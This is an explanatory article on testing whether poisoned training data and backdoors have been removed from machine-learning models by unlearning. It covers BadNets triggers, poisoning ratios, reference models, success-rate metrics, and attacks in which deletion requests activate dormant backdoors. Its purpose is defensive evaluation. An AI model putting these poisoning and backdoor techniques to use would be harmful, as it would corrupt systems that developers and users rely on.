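# Measuring whether backdoors and poisoned data have been removed from a model

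## Poisoned data, backdoors and what it means to remove them

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior activated by a trigger in the input, to cause a mistake about one particular person or object, or just to make the model work badly. The model's owner often discovers the tampering only after training has finished, and must then undo its effect or retrain the model from scratch.

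Such attacks predate today's neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists the first ones as a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters. Backdoors first appeared in image models.

### How a few altered examples change a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a picture of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. A neural network does this with layers of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The developer supplies examples $x_i$, each with a label $z_i$, and an algorithm searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the total error on them small:

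$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(F_\theta(x_i), z_i)$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$, and the loss $L$ measures how far that output is from the label. In practice, the algorithm passes over the data many times and adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch. The developer then checks the finished network's accuracy on examples left out of training.

The total training error counts clean and altered examples in the same way. If a hundred altered pictures contradict thousands of clean ones showing the same kind of input, the network will mostly learn from the clean ones. But an attacker can give the altered pictures a feature that no clean picture has. The network can then reduce its error on both groups by learning the ordinary task plus an extra rule for that feature, which no clean example contradicts.

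A small share of bad data can do harm even without such a feature. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, cite earlier work in which false labels on 3 per cent of the training data significantly weakened a detector. In their own attack on a spam filter for social networks, 1.75 per cent was enough.

### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and indiscriminate poisoning

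A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*, using a classifier for handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a small patch of bright pixels (in one version a single pixel) to the bottom right corner of each copy, and added the copies to the training set with false labels. That corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so the trigger never occurs by accident. In one variant the false label was the next digit up, so a marked 7 was labelled as an 8. The resulting network gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99 per cent of marked test images. Its average error on unmarked images was 0.48 per cent, against 0.50 per cent for a network trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy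 would not have noticed the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a detector of American road signs. One of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified over 90 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

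The attacker in *BadNets* is a dishonest contractor who trains the network for a customer and so controls the whole training process. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) uses the same kind of patch to model a weaker attacker, who can only plant samples on web pages that a developer later scrapes. The poisoned samples, which are training examples the attacker altered or inserted, look much the same in both cases.

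Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify chosen inputs, with no trigger at test time. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a survey, gives the example of a face-recognition system that misidentifies a single person. The attacker causes the error through the training data, so the person's photograph needs no mark. The survey counts backdoors as a special kind of targeted attack, though usage in the field varies. The trigger matters for measurement because a tester can add a known trigger to thousands of inputs and count the results, whereas a targeted attack without one may affect only one image.

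Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Cao and Yang describe an attack in which Nelson and colleagues sent messages containing words common in legitimate email to a spam trap (an address set up to collect junk mail). A filter trained on the collected mail then classified 60 per cent of legitimate messages as spam. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) reports results for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy was 81.67 per cent with 750 poisoned photographs and 69.62 per cent with 1,250. Networks retrained without the poison reached about 89 per cent.

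The spam-trap messages were spam, so their labels were correct. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also falsifies the labels, as in *BadNets*. Someone checking the data for wrong labels might catch dirty-label samples, but clean-label samples would pass, and the changes to them are often too faint to see.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain samples. The samples given to the unlearning method for removal are called the forget set. The most direct way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch, running the original training procedure on the data without the forget set. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $D_f$ the forget set, retraining produces $A(D \setminus D_f)$.

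*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, calls a method exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as $A(D \setminus D_f)$. An approximate method only comes close, either in the weights or in behaviour. The definition uses a distribution because starting weights and the order of examples change from run to run, so even two retrainings on the same data produce different networks.

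Retraining takes a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training deep image networks often took weeks on many processors, and developers have to retrain in full each time they discover more poison. Goel and colleagues point out that developers may also want to keep a service running in the meantime. Approximate methods are meant to avoid full retraining, and their appeal depends on how much less computation they use. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed each method they tested a tenth of the original training computation and considered even that generous.

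Retraining removes only the poison that the developer has found. If half of the poisoned samples remain in the data, the new model learns from them. Goel and colleagues, and more recently *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), therefore do not accept a naively retrained model as the gold standard when some of the poison is undetected.

Repair was one of the original purposes of unlearning, though people now associate it mostly with privacy law and the "right to be forgotten". Cao and Yang gave three reasons for wanting a system to forget data: privacy, security and usability. Their security example was an anomaly detector whose training data an attacker had "polluted" (their word for poisoned), and which had to forget the polluted samples to become safe again. One of their test systems was a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining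 it to forget a polluted sample took more than a day on real data, while their method took less than a second.

The speed came from Zozzle's classifier, which works from counts, such as how many malicious programs in the training data contain a certain feature. If 40 of 200 malicious programs contain it, the probability is 40/200. To remove one polluted program that has the feature, the system subtracts one from each count and uses 39/199, exactly what retraining would have produced. A deep network instead learns through a long series of small updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one, so removing one sample can alter every later step. Cao and Yang recognised this difficulty for iterative algorithms and proposed resuming training from the old solution without the unwanted sample. That gives the same result as retraining if the algorithm can converge to only one solution,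 but deep networks can converge to many.

Developers can train a model in a way that makes later deletion easier. In a scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues, described in the survey by Xue and colleagues, the developer splits the data into separate shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. To forget a sample, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it. If poisoned samples were spread across every shard, every sub-model would need retraining, and most of the saving in computation would be lost.

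### Three meanings of "removed"

People who say they have removed a backdoor may mean that the bad behaviour no longer appears. To check this, a tester measures the trigger success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen answer. For targeted poisoning, the tester checks the model's answers on the inputs the attacker targeted, and for indiscriminate poisoning, its general accuracy. This testing takes little effort, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

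They may instead mean that the model matches one that was never trained on the poisoned data. Cao and Yang defined "completeness" in this sense, as the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. This is usually a stricter test than asking for the bad behaviour to disappear, but a clean model makes mistakes too. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on road signs, the accuracy of their clean network fell from 90 to 82 per cent, although it had no backdoor. A repaired network that still misreads some marked signs may therefore no longer have a backdoor.

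The strongest claim of removal is that no trace of the poisoned samples can be detected, even one that doesn't affect any output. A common way to check this is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given sample was in its training data. If the test finds no trace, a stronger test might still find one.

A model can pass the behavioural check and fail the other two. Suppose a bright patch makes the digit classifier read a 7 as an 8, and someone trains it further on patched 7s until it answers 1 instead. The trigger success rate for these images is now zero, because the model no longer gives the attacker's chosen answer. But it does not match a network that was never poisoned, which would ignore the patch and answer 7. Comparing its answers to the same digit with and without the patch also shows that the patch still has an effect, which is a trace of the poison.

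A better repair might restore the answer 7 but leave part of the backdoor in the network. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) whose only function appeared to be recognising the trigger. If those filters survived the repair, the network's predictions could match a clean network's on every test image, while inspecting its weights could still reveal the poisoning.

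Pawelczyk and colleagues built a poison that can be detected in a model even though it causes no bad behaviour. They added faint random noise to 1.5 per cent of the training images and kept a record of it. The noise has no significant effect on accuracy, but a tester can use the record to detect that the model depends on the noise. They then ran eight unlearning methods with the complete list of poisoned samples as the forget set. Most of the resulting models passed a standard membership test, but a test using the recorded noise showed that none of the methods had fully removed the samples' influence. When the standard test is set to raise few false alarms, it identifies few training samples, so a pass under those conditions is weak evidence of removal. Xue and colleagues cite a similar conflict, reported by Jeon and colleagues, in which a model passed one verification criterion for unlearning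 and failed another.

How thorough removal must be depends on its purpose. A person who has asked a company to delete private data can reasonably insist that no trace remains. Goel and colleagues argue that repair is a different problem, because poisoned samples need no privacy and the developer wants correct answers on the inputs that the poison affected. Some privacy methods push the model towards an evenly spread guess on the forgotten samples, but a repaired model should recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign.

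Leftover traces can still matter to someone repairing a model if they make the bad behaviour easier to bring back. In another *BadNets* experiment, a user retrained the last three layers of a backdoored American road-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, while a comparison network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the American network still responded to it after retraining. The experiment shows that traces of a backdoor can carry over into a new task, but it doesn't evaluate any repair method, because the retraining wasn't meant to remove the backdoor.

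### Poison as damage and poison as a test

Researchers also poison data themselves to test whether an unlearning method works or whether a company has deleted data as promised. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), Sommer and colleagues propose that a few privacy-minded users put private backdoors into the data they give to a service. These users later ask the service to delete their data, then query the model with their own triggers. If the triggers still work, the service has probably kept the data. No single query is conclusive, so the users send many to gain confidence.

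Pawelczyk and colleagues use planted poison to test unlearning methods rather than companies. They poison the data, train a model and measure the poison's effect, then run the unlearning method on all the poisoned samples and measure again. The first measurement is essential because, without it, a backdoor that the model never learned would look like one that had been successfully removed.

A planted test differs from a real attack mainly in how much the defender knows. The tester has a list of every poisoned sample and knows the trigger or the noise, whereas the victim of an attack may know neither the trigger nor the number of poisoned samples. Goel and colleagues write α for the identified fraction, the share of poisoned samples that the defender has found. In the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues α is 1, but after a real attack it may be far lower. Success with the full list therefore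 doesn't show that a method can repair a model from a partial one, though a method that fails even with the full list is unlikely to do better with less.

Passing a test based on a planted backdoor is also weaker evidence than failing it, at least where the party under test has a motive to cheat. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) reports experiments in which a dishonest provider tries to get past Sommer and colleagues' backdoor check. The check caught one form of cheating with high probability but missed another, which was based on retraining. This second form made no direct use of the partly backdoored data that the user had asked the provider to delete, so the resulting model never acquired the backdoor.

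## Stating the threat and choosing a model to compare with

A trigger success rate is hard to interpret on its own because clean models make mistakes too. A rate of 5 per cent is no sign of a backdoor if a clean model scores the same, but if the clean model scores 0.5 per cent, the trigger still works ten times as often as it does on a clean model. Testing also requires knowing which trigger to try. Before measuring anything, a developer should therefore write down the suspected attack and choose a reference model, trained in the same way but without any of the poisoned data.

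### What to write down

NIST describes attackers by six capabilities: control of some training data, its labels, the model's weights, the source code and the test inputs, and the ability to query the finished model. These capabilities determine whether unlearning can help. If the attacker only planted samples, the developer may be able to find them in the data set and train a clean model without them. An attacker who changed the weights directly leaves no samples to put in a forget set. If the attacker changed the training code, retraining with that code could plant the backdoor again. NIST mentions two settings in which outsiders can reach the weights: the supply chain, where a supplier adds malicious code to a model, and federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send weight updates to a central server.

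Backdoors are the only attacks in NIST's taxonomy that need control of both the training data and the test inputs, so the developer should also note how a trigger would reach the deployed model. A car's camera can pick up a sticker on a road sign, but an exact pattern of pixels is useful only to someone who can submit image files.

What to measure depends on the attacker's goal. NIST classes backdoors and targeted poisoning as integrity violations, because they make the model give the answers the attacker wants. It classes indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack, because users can no longer rely on the model. A developer who doesn't know the goal has to measure trigger success, error on the targeted inputs and general accuracy, since Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a method can undo one kind of poisoning and fail on another.

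The developer should also say whether the defence has poisoned samples, clean data, the weights, the trigger, and the original training data and code, because each missing item rules something out. Measuring trigger success directly requires the trigger, and retraining requires the original data. A tester without the weights can only send queries, which isn't enough for Pawelczyk and colleagues' test with recorded noise, because that test uses gradients (how the model's loss changes as the input changes).

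How the developer found the poisoned samples also matters. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified samples are a random selection from all the poisoned ones, as they would be if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the training data. Such an inspection also lets the developer estimate the identified fraction α. If inspectors check a random tenth of the data and recognise every poisoned sample in it, α is about 0.1. The developer can't estimate α from a tip-off about one website, and the samples from that site may not resemble the other poisoned samples.

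The right model to compare with depends on whether the developer knows all, some or none of the poisoned samples, and on whether the person requesting deletion might be the attacker.

### When every poisoned sample is known

Researchers have a complete list of the poisoned samples mostly in experiments, where they planted the samples themselves. In such experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues poison the training data, train a model and measure the poison's effect, apply unlearning, and then measure again. They compare the result with a network retrained without the poisoned samples. This is the right reference when the list is complete, because the network's training data then contains no poison.

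The reference model is necessary because a model's accuracy on the forget set doesn't show whether it has forgotten that data. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain this with unpoisoned pictures. A network that has forgotten every picture of one class should fail on those pictures. But a network that has forgotten a random selection of pictures should still classify most of them correctly, because it learned the same classes from others, so low accuracy would be a sign of damage. If the original network misclassified the forgotten pictures, nobody can say in advance how the new network should classify them.

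A tester can put the poisoned, repaired and reference models on one scale. If $m$ is the measured quantity, the share of the poison's effect that the repair removed is

$$\frac{m_{\text{poisoned}} - m_{\text{repaired}}}{m_{\text{poisoned}} - m_{\text{reference}}}$$

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 1,250 poisoned photographs, further training on the clean photographs raised accuracy from 69.62 to 86.69 per cent, while retrained networks reached 89.24 per cent. The further training therefore recovered 87 per cent of the lost accuracy. If the poison had little effect on accuracy, the denominator of this percentage is small, and random differences between runs can change the result greatly.

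### When only some of the poison is known

Let $D_p$ be all the poisoned samples in the training data $D$, and let $D_f$ be the ones the developer has found. The fraction found is $\alpha = |D_f|/|D_p|$. Retraining without $D_f$ gives the model $A(D \setminus D_f)$, which is still trained on the poisoned samples the developer missed. Suppose an attacker poisons 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and the developer finds 80 per cent of them. A hundred poisoned images remain, or 0.2 per cent of the data. Goel and colleagues found that retraining failed to remove the harm in this situation, and they saw similar trends when they initially poisoned only 0.2 per cent of the data.

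A developer who used this retrained model as the standard could choose the worse repair. Suppose the retrained model's trigger success rate is 90 per cent, one unlearning method produces a model with a rate of 85 per cent, and another brings the rate down to 2 per cent. The developer would prefer the first method because its result is closer to the retrained model, even though it left the backdoor almost intact.

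Goel and colleagues instead use $A(D \setminus D_p)$, a model trained without any of the poison, found or not, as the reference. They propose judging a method by how large α must be for its corrected accuracy to reach a chosen fraction of the reference model's, such as 0.9. Corrected accuracy is accuracy by the true labels on the inputs the poison affected. The same model is the reference for accuracy on all other inputs. Retraining without the examples on the incomplete list is still worth including in the comparison, because it is what the developer would otherwise do.

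The victim of a real attack can't train this reference because that requires the full list of poisoned samples. The developer can instead rehearse by planting a known poison in a copy of the data, giving the unlearning method only part of the list of planted samples, and comparing the outcome with a model trained without any of them. The copy may still contain the real attacker's samples, but they should hardly affect the result if the planted trigger is a different one. This rehearsal measures how well the method works with a partial list, but the result is less informative if the planted poison is unlike the real one.

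### When no poisoned sample is known

A developer who downloaded a finished model may have its weights but none of its training data. The developer can still edit the model, for instance by training it further on clean images, or on correctly labeled images that contain a suspected trigger. Afterwards, it is hard to know which trigger to test.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers searched backdoored image networks for alternative triggers, which are patterns other than the attacker's own that also produce the attacker's answer. They trained the networks further on correctly labelled images carrying these patterns, then searched again. On CIFAR-10, trigger success afterwards stayed above 95 per cent for three of the attacks on both network designs they tried. For a fourth attack, it dropped to near chance on CIFAR-10 but remained high on CIFAR-100, a similar collection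 with a hundred classes. A developer in this position should therefore test any known trigger and also search the repaired model for new ones.

A search for triggers needs a clean model for comparison, because small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can mislead even a network that nobody has poisoned. A thorough search will therefore find apparent triggers in almost any model. If the developer has enough trusted data, a model of the same design trained on that data can serve as the reference. Its training data will differ from the original's, so the two models will classify many images differently for harmless reasons. It's therefore better to compare how often the triggers succeed on each model than to compare the models' outputs image by image.

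### When the person requesting deletion is the attacker

So far the forget set has contained harmful samples, so removing them could be expected to help. Removal can instead cause harm if an attacker chooses the forget set. An attacker who has contributed training data can leave a dormant backdoor in the model and later activate it by having chosen samples deleted, perhaps citing the right to be forgotten.

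Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* by submitting the deletion requests in ten equal batches and retraining the network from scratch after each one. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate was 0.45 per cent before any deletion, 5.24 per cent after half of the requests and 77.66 per cent after all of them. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 87 per cent.

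Three later papers found similar jumps with other ways of deleting data: *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table gives their CIFAR-10 figures in per cent. Gradient-based deletion adjusts the weights directly to raise the model's error on the deleted samples. Sharded retraining, a scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues, retrains only the affected sub-models.

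| Paper | Deletion method | Trigger success before | Trigger success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full retraining | 0.45 | 77.66 | 86.83 | 86.95 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient-based | 37.4 | 86.3 | 90.8 | 79.4 |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Five approximate methods | 28.3 | 78.2 to 92.7 | 70.8 | 62.2 to 71.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gradient-based | 12.67 | 87.87 | 93.35 | 83.24 |
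| Zhao and colleagues | Sharded retraining | 8.91 | 89.01 | 91.39 | 90.82 |

Trigger success rates before deletion differ widely. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 37.4 per cent, which anyone who tested the right trigger would notice, although they write that their model shows no obvious backdoor at that stage. Zhang and colleagues' rate of 0.45 per cent would not stand out even in such a test. How much the rate rises after deletion also depends on the set-up. When Zhao and colleagues ran the attack by Arazzi and colleagues with gradient-based deletion, trigger success reached only 41.65 per cent, while the original paper reports 78.6 per cent for a similar method.

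As a control, Liu and colleagues deleted the same number of samples at random. Trigger success was then 26.7 per cent, compared with 86.3 per cent after deleting the samples the attacker chose. They also tested an attacker who had poisoned nothing and only chose what to delete. When this attacker controlled a tenth of the training data, the gradient-based method gave a trigger success rate of 72.3 per cent, against 1.8 per cent in the control. This second comparison is weaker because its control used a random trigger as well as random deletions, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the deletions.

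Several checks a developer might rely on would miss these attacks. Zhang and colleagues made the deletions exact by retraining in full, and the backdoor still appeared. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor in their results. It does fall with gradient-based deletion, but Zhao and colleagues saw a comparable fall after deleting the same number of clean samples. Accuracy on the forget set can also be misleading. With one method, Arazzi and colleagues saw it drop from 78.8 per cent to zero, which looks like successful forgetting, while trigger success rose to 92.7 per cent. Keeping the unlearning method secret offers little protection. When Liu and colleagues prepared the no-poisoning attack for one unlearning method and ran it against another, trigger success was still between 68 and 78 per cent, compared with 81 to 88 per cent when the methods matched.

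Developers therefore need to measure trigger success after every deletion, even those that look routine, and compare each new model with the one that existed before the first request. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, none of the first five batches raised the trigger success rate by much more than two percentage points, so a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor could have accepted them all. Limiting the size of requests wouldn't have helped much, because each batch contained only ten images.

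The reference model also has to change, because a model retrained without the requested samples is what the attacker wants. Matching it doesn't show that the model is safe. A suitable reference is a model trained without anything the requester contributed, which is possible only if the developer has recorded who supplied which samples. Deleting the same number of random samples, as Liu and colleagues did in their control, shows how much change to expect from an innocent request.

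All of this is harder when the developer doesn't know the trigger. Some programs try to reconstruct triggers from a model, but Zhang and colleagues point out that repeating such a scan after each deletion takes a lot of computation. In Arazzi and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, never identified the right class. Zhang and colleagues suggest examining the samples requested for deletion, using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. This worked well in their tests with full retraining but less well when the training data was split into shards.

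### When no reference model can be trained

A developer who could afford to train a clean model from scratch would normally deploy it instead of repairing the old one. Outside experiments, developers therefore often have no clean model to use as a full reference and need a substitute.

A fixed target can substitute for a comparison model. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) aims for a trigger success rate near random guessing, which is 10 per cent for a task with ten classes. The paper also measures how often the model gives the same triggered images their true labels. This second measure is important because a model so damaged that it guesses at random would meet the 10 per cent target, but would label only about a tenth of the images correctly.

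The 10 per cent target suits test sets that include the attacker's target class, because a clean model will correctly give that label to about a tenth of the images. Zhang, Liu and Zhao and their colleagues all leave the target class out. A clean network with 90 per cent accuracy would then give the attacker's label to only about 1 per cent of the images, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. A repaired model that gives that label to 10 per cent of them is still far from clean.

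A more suitable baseline is how often the repaired model assigns the attacker's label to the same images without the trigger. If adding the trigger raises that rate noticeably, the trigger still has an effect. This comparison needs no second model, but it can't distinguish a leftover backdoor from the ordinary errors that a sticker or patch causes in a clean network.

Another option is to run the four-step protocol on a smaller model that is practical to retrain. This tests the unlearning method, but the result may not hold for the larger model. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that success on one task did not reliably predict success on another.

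### Compute budgets and repeated runs

A report of a removal result should include how much computation the repair used, because the amount affects the result. Pawelczyk and colleagues limited repair to a tenth of the original training, following the approach of an unlearning competition that Google ran in 2023. For their image networks this meant 10 epochs (passes through the training data) out of 100, and for their language model 1 epoch out of 10. With 1,250 poisoned photographs, further training on clean data gave an accuracy of 83.48 per cent after 2 epochs and 86.69 per cent after 10. The paper lists retrained networks at 87.04 and 89.24 per cent for the same numbers of epochs, so the repair fell short of retraining in both cases.

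The compute budget should also include the search for good settings. In these tests, Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each weight update, and reported the best accuracy. A developer who tries twenty settings, each using a tenth of the compute of full training, has used enough to retrain the model twice. A developer who has no trigger and only part of the list may also be unable to tell which setting removed the most poison.

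Training involves chance, so a single run is unreliable for both the reference and the repaired model. Pawelczyk and colleagues typically averaged 8 runs for image networks and 5 for language models. Zhang and colleagues used 5. Goel and colleagues used 3, as did Zhao and colleagues. A tester should train several references and measure how much they differ, since a gap between the repaired model and the references means little if the references differ from one another by as much.

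More runs are necessary when the outcome is yes or no, as in a targeted attack on one photograph. If eight repaired networks all classify the photograph correctly, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 63 per cent with only three networks. Eight repetitions of the protocol, with a new reference each time and repair limited to 10 per cent of the computation of a full training, take as much computation as 16.8 full trainings.

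### Measures and reference models by situation

| Situation | What to measure | Reference model | Substitute if nobody can train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poisoned samples are known | The poison's effect before and after removal, and clean accuracy | A model retrained without the poisoned samples | The four-step protocol on a smaller model |
| Only some are known | Trigger success and corrected accuracy, with an estimate of α | A model trained without any poison, found or not | A rehearsal with planted poison and a partial list |
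| None are known, but the developer can edit the model | Success of known triggers and of newly found ones | A model of the same design trained on trusted data | The repaired model's answers to the same images without the trigger |
| The person requesting deletion is the attacker | Trigger success after every deletion | A model trained without anything the requester contributed | The model from before the first request, plus random deletions of the same size |

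## Measuring trigger success

Most papers call the trigger success rate the attack success rate, or ASR. They differ over which inputs to count, and this choice alone can change the figure by about ten percentage points.

### The formula and its choices

Let $t$ be the attacker's target class, $f$ the model and $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added. Let $N$ be the set of test inputs whose true class $y$ is not $t$. Then

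$$\text{trigger success rate} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(x,y)\in N}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The formula excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because the target label is correct for them. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) also excludes them from the sum but divides by the size of the whole test set, so with ten equally large classes, even a backdoor that never failed could score no more than 90 per cent. *DHBE* (2023) counts only the non-target images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the rate. However, a repair can change which images the model classifies correctly, so the rates before and after the repair may refer to different images. Testers comparing two models should use the same fixed set of inputs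 for both.

Test inputs should be held out from both training and repair. Some repairs train the model further on triggered images with correct labels, and the model may memorise those labels while the trigger still works on other images. A developer who uses test images to choose a repair's settings needs a fresh set for the final measurement.

The tester should also apply the trigger as the attacker would. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) placed triggers at different positions in the image. A backdoored digit classifier responded to the trigger only near its original position, while a CIFAR-10 network responded to it over a fairly broad area. A tester who put the patch in the wrong corner of a digit could record a low success rate for a backdoor that still works. Copying the trigger from the poisoned samples isn't always reliable either. AdapBlend, one of the attacks in *Prototype-Guided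 Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), uses a different trigger at test time than in training.

Some backdoors have several target classes. In one of the *BadNets* experiments, the attacker's target for each digit was the next digit up. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives a more general formula for such cases, replacing $t$ with $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$, an answer that can depend on the input. The tester should then list the rate for each true class as well as the average. This is also useful with a single target, because some triggers work only on inputs from one class. If a trigger always works on one of nine equally large non-target classes and never on the others, the average is only 11 per cent.

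An attacker may also be content with any wrong answer. For these backdoors, *BadBone* (2026) measures the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. That share includes the model's ordinary mistakes, so it is hard to interpret without a reference model.

Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as an answer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counted a prediction towards the success rate only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, because face-recognition systems often reject less certain matches. A tester should use the deployed system's rule for accepting answers, though a model that writes free text needs a more complex rule.

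### Clean accuracy and corrected accuracy

A low trigger success rate is good news only if the model still works. Two further measures check this. With $E$ as the whole set of test inputs, including the target class, they are

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(x,y)\in N}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=y]$$

Clean accuracy shows whether the repair damaged the model's ordinary performance. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of published defences on CIFAR-100. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, the defences with the lowest trigger success rates also cut clean accuracy to below 10%. Many papers on defences still report trigger success without clean accuracy.

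Goel and colleagues define corrected accuracy for a backdoor over every input with the trigger. The formula above leaves out inputs from the target class so that corrected accuracy and trigger success cover the same inputs. If those inputs were included, a ten-class model that gave the attacker's answer to every triggered image would score 10 per cent for corrected accuracy. Without them, the two rates add up to at most 100 per cent, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that get some other wrong answer.

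The two measures can differ widely. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that also tested 16 repair methods in more than 120,000 experiments, highlights two methods for their consistently low trigger success rates, but both were still poor at restoring the correct labels.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a test set has 10,000 images in ten equally large classes. Removing the target class leaves 9,000 images. The tester adds the trigger to each of these and runs them through the backdoored, repaired and reference models.

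| Model's answer to the 9,000 triggered images | Before repair | After repair | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 8,910 (99%) | 270 (3%) | 90 (1%) |
| Correct class | 90 (1%) | 6,300 (70%) | 8,370 (93%) |
| Another wrong class | 0 | 2,430 (27%) | 540 (6%) |

The reference model gives the target label to 1 per cent of the images although it has no backdoor, so the tester subtracts this rate from the other two. The repaired model's excess over the reference is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points, or 180 images. Before the repair, the excess was 98 points. The share of the effect left is therefore

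$$ \frac{3-1}{99-1}\approx 2\%$$

The repair removed 98 per cent of the backdoor's effect on trigger success, but the repaired model classifies only 70 per cent of the triggered images correctly, against 93 per cent for the reference model. The same calculation for corrected accuracy gives (70 − 1)/(93 − 1), so the repair restored only 75 per cent of the accuracy that the poison had destroyed. The repaired model makes 2,070 more errors on these images than the reference model. Only 180 of these extra errors put an image in the target class, so the trigger success rate does not count the other 1,890.

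Clean accuracy helps explain those errors. If the repaired model gets 94 per cent of the same images right without the trigger, the trigger is still disrupting it, though it now mostly leads to other wrong answers. If the model gets only 71 per cent right without the trigger, the repair has damaged it more generally. Abad and colleagues recommend also reporting what a defence does to a model with no backdoor. Running the same repair on the reference model would show how much of the damage comes from the repair itself.

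### When clean models respond to the trigger

In the example, subtracting the reference rate changes little, but it can change the result completely when the trigger also misleads clean models. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored and clean networks on the same triggered images. Their triggers were patterns computed to push images of one class towards another, and many worked on clean networks too. Across 16 combinations of network, data set and pair of classes, the clean networks gave the target label to between 0 and 96 per cent of the triggered images.

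Two of their results, both for a vision transformer, show how much the clean network's rate matters. With a trigger meant to turn cars into trucks, the success rate was 95 per cent on the backdoored network and 91 per cent on the clean one. With a trigger for blood-cell images, the rates were 89 and 0 per cent. Subtracting the clean network's rate leaves 4 points for the first backdoor and 89 for the second, although the first had the slightly higher raw rate. Even a perfect repair of the first network could leave its trigger success rate at about 91 per cent.

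A tester without a reference model can get some of the same information from a control trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* reports a success rate "with a wrong key", meaning how often a trigger other than the attacker's produces the target label. After a repair, the tester can use a patch that matches the real trigger in size and brightness but was not used in the poisoning. If the two patches produce the target label equally often, the remaining errors are probably ones that any such patch would cause. The control patch must not resemble the real trigger too closely, because a backdoor may also respond to similar patterns.

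*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* handles the missing reference in another way. It compares corrected accuracy after the repair with the same model's clean accuracy before it:

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy before}-\text{corrected accuracy after}}{\text{clean accuracy before}}$$

If clean accuracy is 94 per cent before the repair and corrected accuracy is 70 per cent after it, the ratio is 0.26. The ideal is zero, but even a perfect repair may not reach it, because the trigger can also lower a clean network's accuracy, as the yellow square did in *BadNets*.

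### Sampling error and variation between training runs

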